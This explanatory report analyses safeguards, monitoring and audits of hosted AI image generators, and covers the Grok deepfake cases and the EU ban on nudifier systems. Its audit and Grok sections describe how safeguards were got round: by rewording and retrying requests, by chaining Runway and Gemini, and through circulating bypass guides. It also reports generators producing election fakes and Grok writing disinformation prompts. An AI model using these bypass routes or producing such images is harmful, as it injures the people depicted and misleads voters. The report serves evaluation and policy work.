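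A check that judges one request at a time can't use evidence from the account's other requests. Suppose the input checks mistakenly flag 1% of an ordinary user's requests, and flag 20% of the requests from someone who persistently seeks abusive pictures but words most requests carefully. A single flag is weak evidence of abuse. But if the host reviewed every account with at least five flags in 50 requests, it would review about 98% of the persistent abusers and only about one in 7,000 ordinary users.

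This calculation assumes that mistaken flags are independent, but often they aren't. A midwife who makes breastfeeding leaflets every week may trigger the same nudity filter every time. A count of flags is therefore a poor basis for suspending an account, though it is a good way to choose which accounts to review.

To do this, the host has to log each account's prompts, uploads and results, along with the time and each check's decision. Keeping logs for longer helps the host find patterns that develop slowly, but it also means storing more private pictures that someone could steal. A host could reduce the risk by keeping only the checks' decisions for most requests and the full content for flagged ones. OpenAI's image system cards do not specify what the company logs or how long it keeps the logs.

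The best-documented review of this kind is OpenAI's for biological misuse. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how it works for OpenAI's language models, and OpenAI extended it to image users with Images 2.0. Monitors run on every conversation. If they flag a response as unsafe, the service blocks it and starts an automated review, and human reviewers join when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account, investigate the user further or, in the worst cases, inform the police.

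The offline review uses reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology. These models would be too slow and expensive to run on every picture while the user waits, but an offline review can take several minutes and read a long history. OpenAI also gives the review the image monitor's findings. The review can then connect, for example, a harmless-looking drawing of laboratory equipment with questions about a dangerous organism that the same person typed a week earlier.

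The user may already have the information by the time the review finds a pattern. Suspension only prevents further requests from that account, and a user who spreads the questions across several accounts might never show a pattern. OpenAI has not published how many image users it has reviewed or suspended under this process, or how many of those suspensions were mistakes, so nobody outside the company can calculate this layer's recall or its false block rate.

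Other kinds of misuse may not get the same attention. The Images 2.5 card mentions broader monitoring and extra evaluations for risks to minors, but it describes a full review process only for biology.

### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

A host that finds misuse can warn the user, switch off some features, or suspend or close the account. A warning makes sense when the user may have misunderstood the rules, as with someone who tries to make a joke picture of a colleague in handcuffs. It makes much less sense for someone who has uploaded known abuse images, because it gives them time to delete evidence and open another account. OpenAI's 24-hour pause for people who seek child abuse material falls between a warning and closing the account.

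A wrong suspension harms the user much more than a wrongly blocked picture, because they may lose years of saved work or a product that depends on the API. Neither the biology post nor the image system cards describe a warning before suspension or a way to appeal.

An appeal is useful only if it adds new information or a different reviewer. If the host sends the same conversation back to the model that flagged it, the model will probably repeat its mistake. A person who hears the user's explanation is more likely to notice that the suspicious questions came from a vaccine researcher. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was developing a way to give vetted institutions fuller access for biological research, which should prevent some of these suspensions.

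### Reporting child sexual abuse material

US law requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services to report it, even if they have already suspended the account. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The law does not require companies to search for CSAM, so the number of reports depends partly on how hard each company looks.

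NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 67,000 AI-linked reports for 2024. The categories of report show that this increase is a bad measure of how much abuse material people made with AI.

| Link to generative AI | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, reported by Amazon AI Services without actionable detail | More than 1.1 million |
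| Unclear how anyone used AI | More than 200,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Other CSAM that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

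Only about 182,000 of the reports, or 12%, clearly concern people who made, altered or possessed such material or tried to make it. About 80% of those involved an existing abuse file, so upload checks probably led to many more reports than checks on generated images.

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory, while the number of files rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. More users, new ways to upload pictures and better detection could all have contributed. The figures do not separate uploads from pictures that OpenAI's models made.

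A report is much more useful if it identifies a suspect or a place. NCMEC says it could not determine the jurisdiction for more than half of the reports from some companies, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. Amazon and xAI improved considerably in early 2026. A host with verified accounts should be able to provide this information easily, but doing so is harder when the request comes through another company's product, even if that company sends an identifier for each user.

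Companies also rarely tell NCMEC that a file is AI-made. From 2023 to 2025 they labelled about 11,000 files as AI-made, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Police need this information to help them judge whether a picture may show a child in danger now. A host that reports its own model's output knows the file is AI-made and should always label it.

Reporting helps other services too. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list, which held 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025 and went to 78 companies. Those companies can then use ordinary hash matching to detect an image that only a classifier could have found the first time.

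### Removal within 48 hours

Adults in fake nude pictures have a newer protection in the US under the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, began enforcing the act's removal rules against platforms a year later. People can ask a platform to remove an intimate picture of them that someone shared without their consent, and the platform then has 48 hours to delete it and any identical copies it knows of. The rule covers AI-made pictures as well as real ones, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

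The Act does not cover every image generator. In a template for warning letters dated 20 May, the FTC (2026) quotes the definition of a covered platform. It must serve the public and either exist mainly as a forum for user content or publish or host non-consensual intimate pictures in the regular course of business. An app with a social feed, like the one Sora had, could well count as such a forum. A service that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it would probably be covered only if it met the publishing or hosting condition. For most hosted generators, the Act will therefore mainly affect the sites where their pictures end up.

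The Take It Down Act's removal duty covers identical copies, which is a weakness because even slight cropping turns a picture into a different file. The FTC suggests that platforms use hashing to stop removed pictures from reappearing, and that they share the hashes through StopNCII.org for adults or NCMEC's voluntary service for minors, which is also called Take It Down but predates the Act's deadline. Perceptual hashing would also catch many cropped copies.

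The victim has to discover the picture before any of this can start, and many people could save copies of it in 48 hours. The councillor could not use the Act, because a faked picture of an arrest is not intimate.

### Repairing the check that failed

A harmful image that gets past a service's safeguards also reveals a weakness in them. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card describes the company's repairs only in outline. The company retrained its reasoning monitor in response to feedback, revised its policies and studied how harm arises in real use. The EU's new ban on systems without adequate safeguards makes such work a legal requirement, since the safeguards must also "correct observed or reported misuse".

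Suppose the councillor reports the fake arrest picture. The host first checks the watermark to confirm that its service generated the picture, then finds the request in its logs to see what each layer decided. The repair depends on what failed. If the output check timed out and the service released the picture anyway, for example, retraining a classifier would not fix the problem.

Suppose every check ran and passed the picture in this case. The written policy banned "deceptive images of public figures", and the monitor did not classify a local councillor as a public figure. Staff rewrite the rule to cover realistic scenes of arrest that show any identifiable person from an uploaded photo. The monitor takes the policy as input, so staff can supply the new wording immediately. The smaller classifiers were trained on pictures that people labelled under the old rule, so the host has to relabel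 them and retrain the classifiers.

The original request becomes a test case, but one case is not enough, because a classifier could learn to block just this photo, or every picture with a police car. Staff therefore write variants with other people, crimes and languages. They also write similar requests that the service should allow, such as the crime novelist's fictional politician. They use some variants for training and keep the rest for testing. Giving each layer different training variants would help stop the repair from making the layers more alike, the danger that Popov and Littlewood identified in software testing.

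The retest has to measure both missed prohibited requests and wrongly blocked ordinary ones. If the repaired service stops all 100 of the variants that staff kept back for testing, its true miss rate on such requests could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it also allows all of 10,000 ordinary requests, it could still be wrongly blocking up to 3 in 10,000, or 1.2 million pictures a week for a service that handles 4 billion. A large host therefore needs a very large sample of ordinary requests, or a gradual release during which it monitors the number of blocks. It should also rerun its older tests, because a model can get worse at one category while improving at another.

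Finally, the host can run the repaired check on recent pictures it still has, because the councillor is unlikely to be the only victim and the others may not know the pictures exist.

### Testing for child abuse material

This kind of repair is much harder for CSAM, because the tests themselves may be illegal. To test a fix, a developer has to try to make the model produce an abuse image, and if the fix has failed, the developer will have created one. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British charity that works to remove such images, explained that testers could commit an offence by accident. A UK government memorandum concluded that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked.

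The UK has started to change this with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April and lets ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers. Those testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The government also wanted the defence to cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to Hanson's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a Home Office minister's letter to another member of the House of Lords.

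Ministers must make regulations before anyone can be authorised under the Act, and Parliament must approve those regulations under the procedure specified in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Only some parts of the Act were in force by early July, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A British defence would not protect a developer from prosecution in another country where it ran the same test.

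Without such permission, a developer can test the parts separately, for example by checking whether the service blocks images of nude adults and whether it recognises children in ordinary clothes. Good results on both tests are encouraging but do not establish that the service would block an image combining the two.

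## What tests of complete services have found

A service can do well in tests of its separate parts and still show users pictures that violate its policies, for instance because its layers share a weakness. Testers can check for this by sending requests to the complete service and examining what it returns. When OpenAI did this in September 2026, about one attempt in a hundred ended with a violating picture. Some outside groups have reported failure rates of 80% or more. The rates seem to differ largely because these groups made different requests and counted failures differently.

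### OpenAI's test of Images 2.5

OpenAI ran the same set of deliberately difficult prompts through the main Images 2.5 model, a faster version and the older Images 2.0. Each attempt ended in a block, a picture that an automated grader considered safe, or a policy-violating picture that the service would have shown.

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Violative picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, main model | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
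| Images 2.5, faster model | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The main model's failure rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which exactly one system failed. If, for example, Images 2.0 alone failed on 20 prompts and the main model alone failed on 10, that would be weak evidence of improvement, because two equally safe systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

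Both new models produced significantly more safe pictures than Images 2.0 and triggered significantly fewer blocks. This is good for users if the pictures were useful, but OpenAI does not report whether they were.

The results for the main model varied a lot between categories. The last column gives the failure rate of Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violative picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
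|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Criminal wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

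Sexual and political prompts both led to very few violative pictures, but for different reasons. For sexual prompts, this was mainly because the service blocked 89.1% of them. It blocked only 9.2% of the political prompts, and 90.4% produced a safe picture. If every check had failed, up to 90% of the sexual prompts would have produced a violative picture, compared with at most 10% of the political ones.

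Many of the political pictures may have been rated safe because the model turned the requests into something harmless, but OpenAI's policy may also permit much of what the prompts asked for. The grader may also have passed some realistic pictures because nothing in them showed that the event was invented.

The service's checks performed worst on criminal wrongdoing. The service let through nearly three violating pictures for every ten attempts it blocked, so the checks caught at most 78% of the attempts they should have blocked. For sexual content, the figure was at most 99%. These are upper limits because some of the blocked attempts might have produced acceptable pictures.

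Some of the apparent improvements are tiny. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each category, but the smallest number that fits the extremism percentages is 39. If there were 39 prompts, the fall from 2.56% to zero reflects a difference of one picture, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

The test also leaves out false blocks, because OpenAI wrote every prompt to produce a violative picture.

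### The Brennan Center's election images

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested image generators before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The study ran from February to August, and the researchers repeated the image requests in October.

Researchers first asked chatbots about election conspiracy theories. The chatbots rejected all of them, even when pressed, explains Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The researchers then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of the same theories. Most declined because this would help spread disinformation, but xAI's Grok wrote the prompts.

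The results for image requests were less reassuring, as all six generators produced convincing fakes in the spring. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a picture of someone pushing a pile of postal votes into a drop box, a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on a voter registration event.

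*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that in October only one of the six companies showed real safety improvements. Two others had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little, according to *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
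| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made cartoons instead, or refused |
| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Made some fakes but refused to draw an executive order restricting mail voting | Drew the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Little change |

OpenAI's change is sensible because a cartoon of ballot fraud can still make a political point, but hardly anyone would mistake it for evidence. The change may hinder people with legitimate uses, such as a teacher who wants a realistic picture for a lesson on election security. Ahmed describes only deceptive requests, so it is unclear from his account whether ChatGPT now draws cartoons for the teacher too.

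OpenAI also fixed an inconsistency between two modes of ChatGPT. In the spring, the slower mode would make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo only with a label saying it was fictional, and refused to remove the label. The faster mode was willing to provide the memo without the label. In October, the faster mode drew a cartoon and the slower one refused. A provider that tests only its most careful mode would miss a weakness like this.

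When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it quietly changed the request instead of refusing it and produced someone handling ordinary mail. The researchers then asked Gemini to put the ballots back, and it did. Runway's safeguard had worked, and the weak layer was Gemini's check on the uploaded picture and the instruction together. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better, although a refusal from Runway would not have stopped anyone from asking Gemini for the whole picture.

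"More willing than ever" seems too strong a title for these results. Meta AI agreed to something it had refused in April, but the reported changes to Gemini were in realism and labelling, and most of the other generators changed little. The results are still discouraging, because only one company had clearly improved after half a year, even with an election approaching.

The researchers also asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most answered wrongly, even about pictures they had made. A California law requiring large providers to include provenance data took effect in August. Norden told Hendrix that in a later test, only Gemini read the metadata and did better. Gemini's lack of a visible watermark therefore matters, because many people will not find the invisible one by asking a chatbot.

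### False news on request

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, evaluated Sora 2 two weeks after its launch. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They left out six others about named public officials because Sora's rules excluded videos of public figures. Two analysts entered each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings.

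Sora made a video for 11 of the 20 false claims on the first attempt and for 16 (80%) after further attempts. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an invented presenter reading the claim. Others showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a decision the company had never made. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. It refused the other four claims, two of them medical, and Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why it treated those differently.

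Twenty claims is a small sample. If we treat them as a random selection of recent false claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even 58% would be a very poor result for a service whose output checks caught at least 95% of policy-violating videos in every category OpenAI tested, though none of those categories was invented news.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that its policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acts when it detects misuse. It also pointed to the visible moving watermark and the metadata on each video. NewsGuard's analysts found that a free online tool could remove the watermark, though this left some blurring.

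On 10 October the analysts got Sora to generate a video resembling a head of state, which its rules should have prevented. They tried again from several accounts on 15 and 16 October, without success. OpenAI may have fixed the check in between, or the first attempt may have succeeded by chance.

A year later NewsGuard reported the same percentage for still pictures. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published in late October, reported that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

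This seems to conflict with the Brennan Center's finding, in the same month, that ChatGPT had improved. The most likely explanation is that the Brennan Center mostly asked for fake evidence of a rigged voting process, while NewsGuard asked for false pictures of candidates. The Brennan Center had also contacted the major AI companies when it published its study in August, then reused the same prompts in October. OpenAI could have improved its handling of fake ballots and memos without doing much about candidates.

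### Why the results disagree

OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.35% for political prompts, and NewsGuard reports 80% for false claims about candidates. Both figures could be correct.

OpenAI counts a picture as a failure only if it breaks OpenAI's policy, while NewsGuard counts any picture that supports a false claim, even if the policy allows it. For example, a generated picture of a candidate asleep during a debate could be false and damaging without breaking any rule. In that case, NewsGuard would record a failure and OpenAI would record a safe picture. Outside tests are useful because a provider that measures its service against its own policy cannot discover that the policy is too narrow.

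Policies also differ between companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too* reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators for pictures of 15 well-known people at a protest and found that their restrictions varied. Whether a picture counts as a failure can therefore depend on the policy of the service that produced it. The Brennan Center's researchers received a reply from Grok stating that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities, so by that standard its output broke no rules.

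The choice of prompts can change the result for the same product. In April, OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 implied a failure rate of about 0.87%. In September, when OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for Images 2.5, its rate was 1.64%. OpenAI had changed how it evaluated harm between the two tests, so the increase is poor evidence that the service got worse. But small differences between companies' own figures mean very little if one company's figure for the same product can nearly double.

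Even the ranking of services can change. When the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked chatbots for fake news graphics in the summer of 2026, only Meta AI refused (Zahn, 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*). In the Brennan Center's test, Meta AI was one of two services that had got worse by October, while ChatGPT had improved. CORRECTIV warned that other prompts could give different results.

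Reported failure rates may be too low if OpenAI's automated grader overlooks the same things as the monitor, or too high if people looking for failures count doubtful pictures as convincing. OpenAI and NewsGuard also have a commercial interest in the results, since OpenAI sells the service and NewsGuard sells data that could help correct it.

Testers may not be using the same product as the public. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots through an API, OpenAI objected that this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but API results also matter because other companies build products on the API. AI or Not, which sells software for detecting AI-made content, reported in 2026 that it had obtained fake identity documents in 69 of 75 attempts. Two services, including ChatGPT, refused to make documents for minors in their apps but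 made them through their APIs. These findings come from a vendor's press release and should be treated with some caution. If they are correct, the two apps had a layer of safeguards that their APIs lacked.

### One attempt or a hundred

A low failure rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If the service fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

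1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Researchers obtained prohibited images from leading services in June and October 2026, according to *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, 2026) and *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026). After the June case, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against the type of prompt used.

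A demonstrated failure shows that a service can fail, but not how often, unless the researchers also report how many attempts they made. The same alarming picture could appear in a news story whether the service fails once in 10,000 attempts or every other time.

The generators in the Brennan Center's test probably failed on well over 1% of these requests. Suppose its researchers had run 100 prompts on each of six generators, and each generator failed 1% of the time. Each would have a 63% chance of failing at least once, but the chance that all six would do so is only about 6%. Norden also said that every generator made "at least a decent number" of deceptive pictures.

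Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. At one extreme, a service might fail every time on 1% of prompts and block the rest. Someone who repeated a single randomly chosen prompt 100 times would then have a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, while someone who tried 100 different prompts would still have a 63% chance.

NewsGuard's Sora test gives a rough idea of how much retrying can help. Sora refused nine of the 20 claims at first, but five of those nine led to a video after one or two rewordings, raising the success rate from 55% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 55% chance of success, three attempts would be expected to produce videos for 91% of the claims. The lower actual rate may mean that Sora blocked a few subjects more firmly than others, though with only 20 claims the difference could be chance.

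Failures also accumulate across users. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the 4 billion images people make with OpenAI's tools each week came from a prompt as difficult as those in the September test. At a failure rate of 1.09%, about 4,400 policy-violating images would reach users every week, even if nobody tried twice.

### What a comparable test would need

The existing audits cannot show whether image services are getting safer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave 40 prompts to four generators before the 2024 US election and reported election disinformation in 41% of cases in *Fake Image Factories*. NewsGuard's figure in 2026 was 80%, but this does not show that the problem had doubled, because the two audits used different prompts, services and definitions of failure.

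A test designed to compare services would send the same requests to all of them within a few days. The organisers could publish some of the requests so that outsiders could judge whether they were fair, but they should keep most of them secret. Otherwise a company could fix its service for those requests alone, and the next round would show an improvement that didn't extend to ordinary use.

A test should pair each request that a service should refuse with a similar one that it should allow. For example, a test that includes a request for a fake arrest of a real councillor should also include one for a book cover showing a fictional politician's arrest. Without such pairs, a service might look safest only because it refuses the most requests.

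Graders should not know which company made a picture, and at least two people should judge each one. They would need to judge separately whether the picture breaks the company's own policy and whether it meets a definition of harm that is the same for every company. This would distinguish pictures that the checks should have blocked under the policy from harmful pictures that a gap in the policy permits.

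The organisers would also have to fix the number of attempts and report results after one attempt and after, say, ten. They should test the app, the API and every speed mode separately, and record the date, country and type of account. Since Meta AI's answer to one request changed between April and October, they would need to repeat the test after every major release.

The number of requests a test needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. With about 36 requests per service, a test has an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 80% from one of 50%. For the same chance of distinguishing 1.09% from 1.64%, it would need about 7,000 requests per service if each service received a separate random sample, and somewhat fewer if both received the same prompts and tended to fail on the same ones. Small audits by charities and newsrooms can therefore find large problems, but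 they cannot confirm the small improvements that companies report.

An independent body could do most of this without a company's help, apart from tests involving child sexual abuse, which would need legal authorisation. But outsiders usually cannot see which layer stopped a request, or whether the model would have made a safe picture anyway. The companies would have to supply that information, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0.

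## The Grok image-editing failure and the EU's legal standard

Ordinary use, rather than an audit, revealed the best-known failure of a hosted image generator. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. Grok is part of the social network X, so people could alter a photo and publish the result in the same place. Some made sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing such pictures of well-known women and of minors.

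As in the councillor example, the photo and the instruction can each look harmless, since a clothing shop could also write "put her in swimwear". A service therefore has to judge them together or restrict uploads of real people's photos.

Any single figure for the number of images deserves little weight. Euronews (2026) reported "millions" of sexually explicit images of women and children but gave no method. A sound estimate would need a random sample of Grok's output and a written definition of what counts, because a picture of a woman in a bikini can be sexualised without being explicit. A sample of public posts would miss images that users kept private, and reviewers could rarely tell whether the person shown had consented.

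### What each restriction left open

In January xAI limited some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. This access control reduced the number of people who could request pictures, but subscribers could still get the same pictures as before.

The company also announced technical restrictions on image generation that month, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Such restrictions work through input checks, the model's own refusals or output checks. Unlike the paywall, they limit what anyone can make, but they don't affect pictures that already exist. In June, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

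IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also describes the problem as hosting. A picture online in June could predate the January restrictions, so the finding is better evidence of a failure to remove pictures than of a failure to stop new ones. The guides raise more concern about the generation checks, though a guide may stop working once the company has read it.

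In September, a survivor of child sexual abuse made a more serious allegation, that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk denied knowing of any naked underage images from Grok. If a user uploads catalogued abuse images to any service, hash matching should block the request before a model has to analyze them.

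### Two explanations for the same pictures

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, now the parent company, and its affiliates. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon alleges they broke the state's consumer law by misrepresenting Grok's safety features and failing to disclose known risks. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield said the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" and had promoted their absence as "spicy mode". *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) also reports that allegation.

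A company spokesperson blamed users, telling Newsweek that people who tried to make this material broke the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said it had promptly tightened its protections and designed them to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people, and that it kept adjusting them as abusers changed tactics.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a user can break the rules deliberately and still succeed with very little effort. The useful evidence would be how often undisguised requests worked in January and after each restriction. The company's public statement contains no such figures, and the courts have not yet ruled on the states' allegations.

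The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* argues that the investigation has to produce results if the DSA is to fulfil its potential. The DSA could apply to Grok because Grok is part of a platform the law covers, but it may not apply to a separate nudification app. SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic.

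### The two bans

EU lawmakers could close that gap because they were already amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026, Parliament proposed a ban on "nudifier" systems that would exempt any system with "effective safety measures", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May and Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57.

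The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. Both points have applied since 2 December 2026.

Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be explicit and cover "that generation or manipulation". A general permission to use someone's face, like the one in Sora's characters feature, would therefore not be enough for a nude picture.

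Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. It has no consent exception. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, explains the change.

The regulation's recitals, its introductory paragraphs, give the lawmakers' reasons. They are not binding by themselves, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* collects them. Recital 12 limits the first ban to realistic depictions of, for example, genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts. The ban applies only if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, even if the setting is absurd. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

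Point (ba) does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A Grok picture that put a woman in an ordinary bikini without her consent could humiliate her and still fall outside point (ba), though it might break other laws. The fake arrest of the councillor also falls outside point (ba).

Under paragraph 1b, an edit also does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual activity. Brightening an existing nude photo or replacing its background is therefore allowed. To apply this rule, an editing service's output check has to compare the result with the upload rather than only detect nudity, because a brightened nude photo and a photo edited to remove someone's clothes may look equally explicit.

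### When a general-purpose generator breaks the law

Paragraph 1a bans a provider from offering a system in two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, as with an app that advertises undressing people. A filter is unlikely to make such an app lawful unless the app can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The tick box on the nudification websites that Shultz and Mantzarlis tested would be a very poor way to do that.

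The second situation is the important one for services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It applies when the prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

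The article tells authorities to judge what is **foreseeable** by considering a system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. If a service edits photos of people and can draw nudity, its provider will find it hard to argue that undressing requests were unforeseeable, particularly after January 2026. This would be harder still if the service had a mode that advertised nudity. The provider has to think about this before launch, when it decides which features to offer and to whom.

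The article sets no rate at which a failure becomes **reproducible**, though one freak picture is presumably not enough. A failure that occurs every time a certain prompt is used is clearly reproducible. The case is less clear for a service that fails at random on 0.52% of difficult sexual prompts, as Images 2.5 did in OpenAI's test. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 41% chance of at least one success. This figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI's category included more than non-consensual imagery. Limiting repeated attempts makes a rare failure harder to reproduce, so access controls and monitoring matter here as well as classifiers.

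Recital 12 requires safeguards to account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. Rewording a request is not a technical modification in any ordinary sense, though retraining a model on new pictures probably is. Under this test, SpaceX's argument that users worked to get round its protections would help only if those users had to do something more elaborate than reword their requests.

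**"Reliably prevent"** covers the whole chain, from training to output checks. The recital is a little softer than the article, since it accepts measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider should have test results, not merely a list of filters. For example, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to produce such output succeeds, a provider would need to run about 3,000 independent attempts and find that none succeeds.

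The requirement to correct misuse makes monitoring, reporting channels and repair legal duties. A provider whose checks were reasonable at launch could still break the law by leaving a reported weakness unfixed. The June findings about Grok came before the ban applied, but a similar report today would put a provider on notice.

Providers can test for child abuse material only where national law gives them a defence. Recital 13 lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and evaluation among the legitimate activities that such a defence can cover, but a recital does not create the defence where national law lacks one.

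The ban is narrower for users. A deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Producing such material by accident does not break the ban, even if the provider's safeguards were poor. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose seems too broad. Criminal law is the more likely remedy against a man who uses an app at home to undress a colleague in a photo.

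### The safeguards that the recital names

Recital 12 names measures that closely match the layers of a hosted service.

| Measure | Where it acts | What it leaves to other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Usage restrictions | Accounts and features | Abuse by people who still have access |
| Data cleaning and refusal training | The model, before release | Abilities that remain and requests that get round the refusals |
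| Runtime prompt guardrails | The request, before generation | Details that the prompt leaves open |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Instructions to the model, and the result | Misuse across several requests |
| Content classification and filtering | Prompts, uploads and finished files | Consent, which a file rarely reveals |
| Abuse detection | Account history | Pictures that users already have |
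| Notice and action (a way to report material and have the provider respond) | After release | Harm that occurs before anyone reports it |

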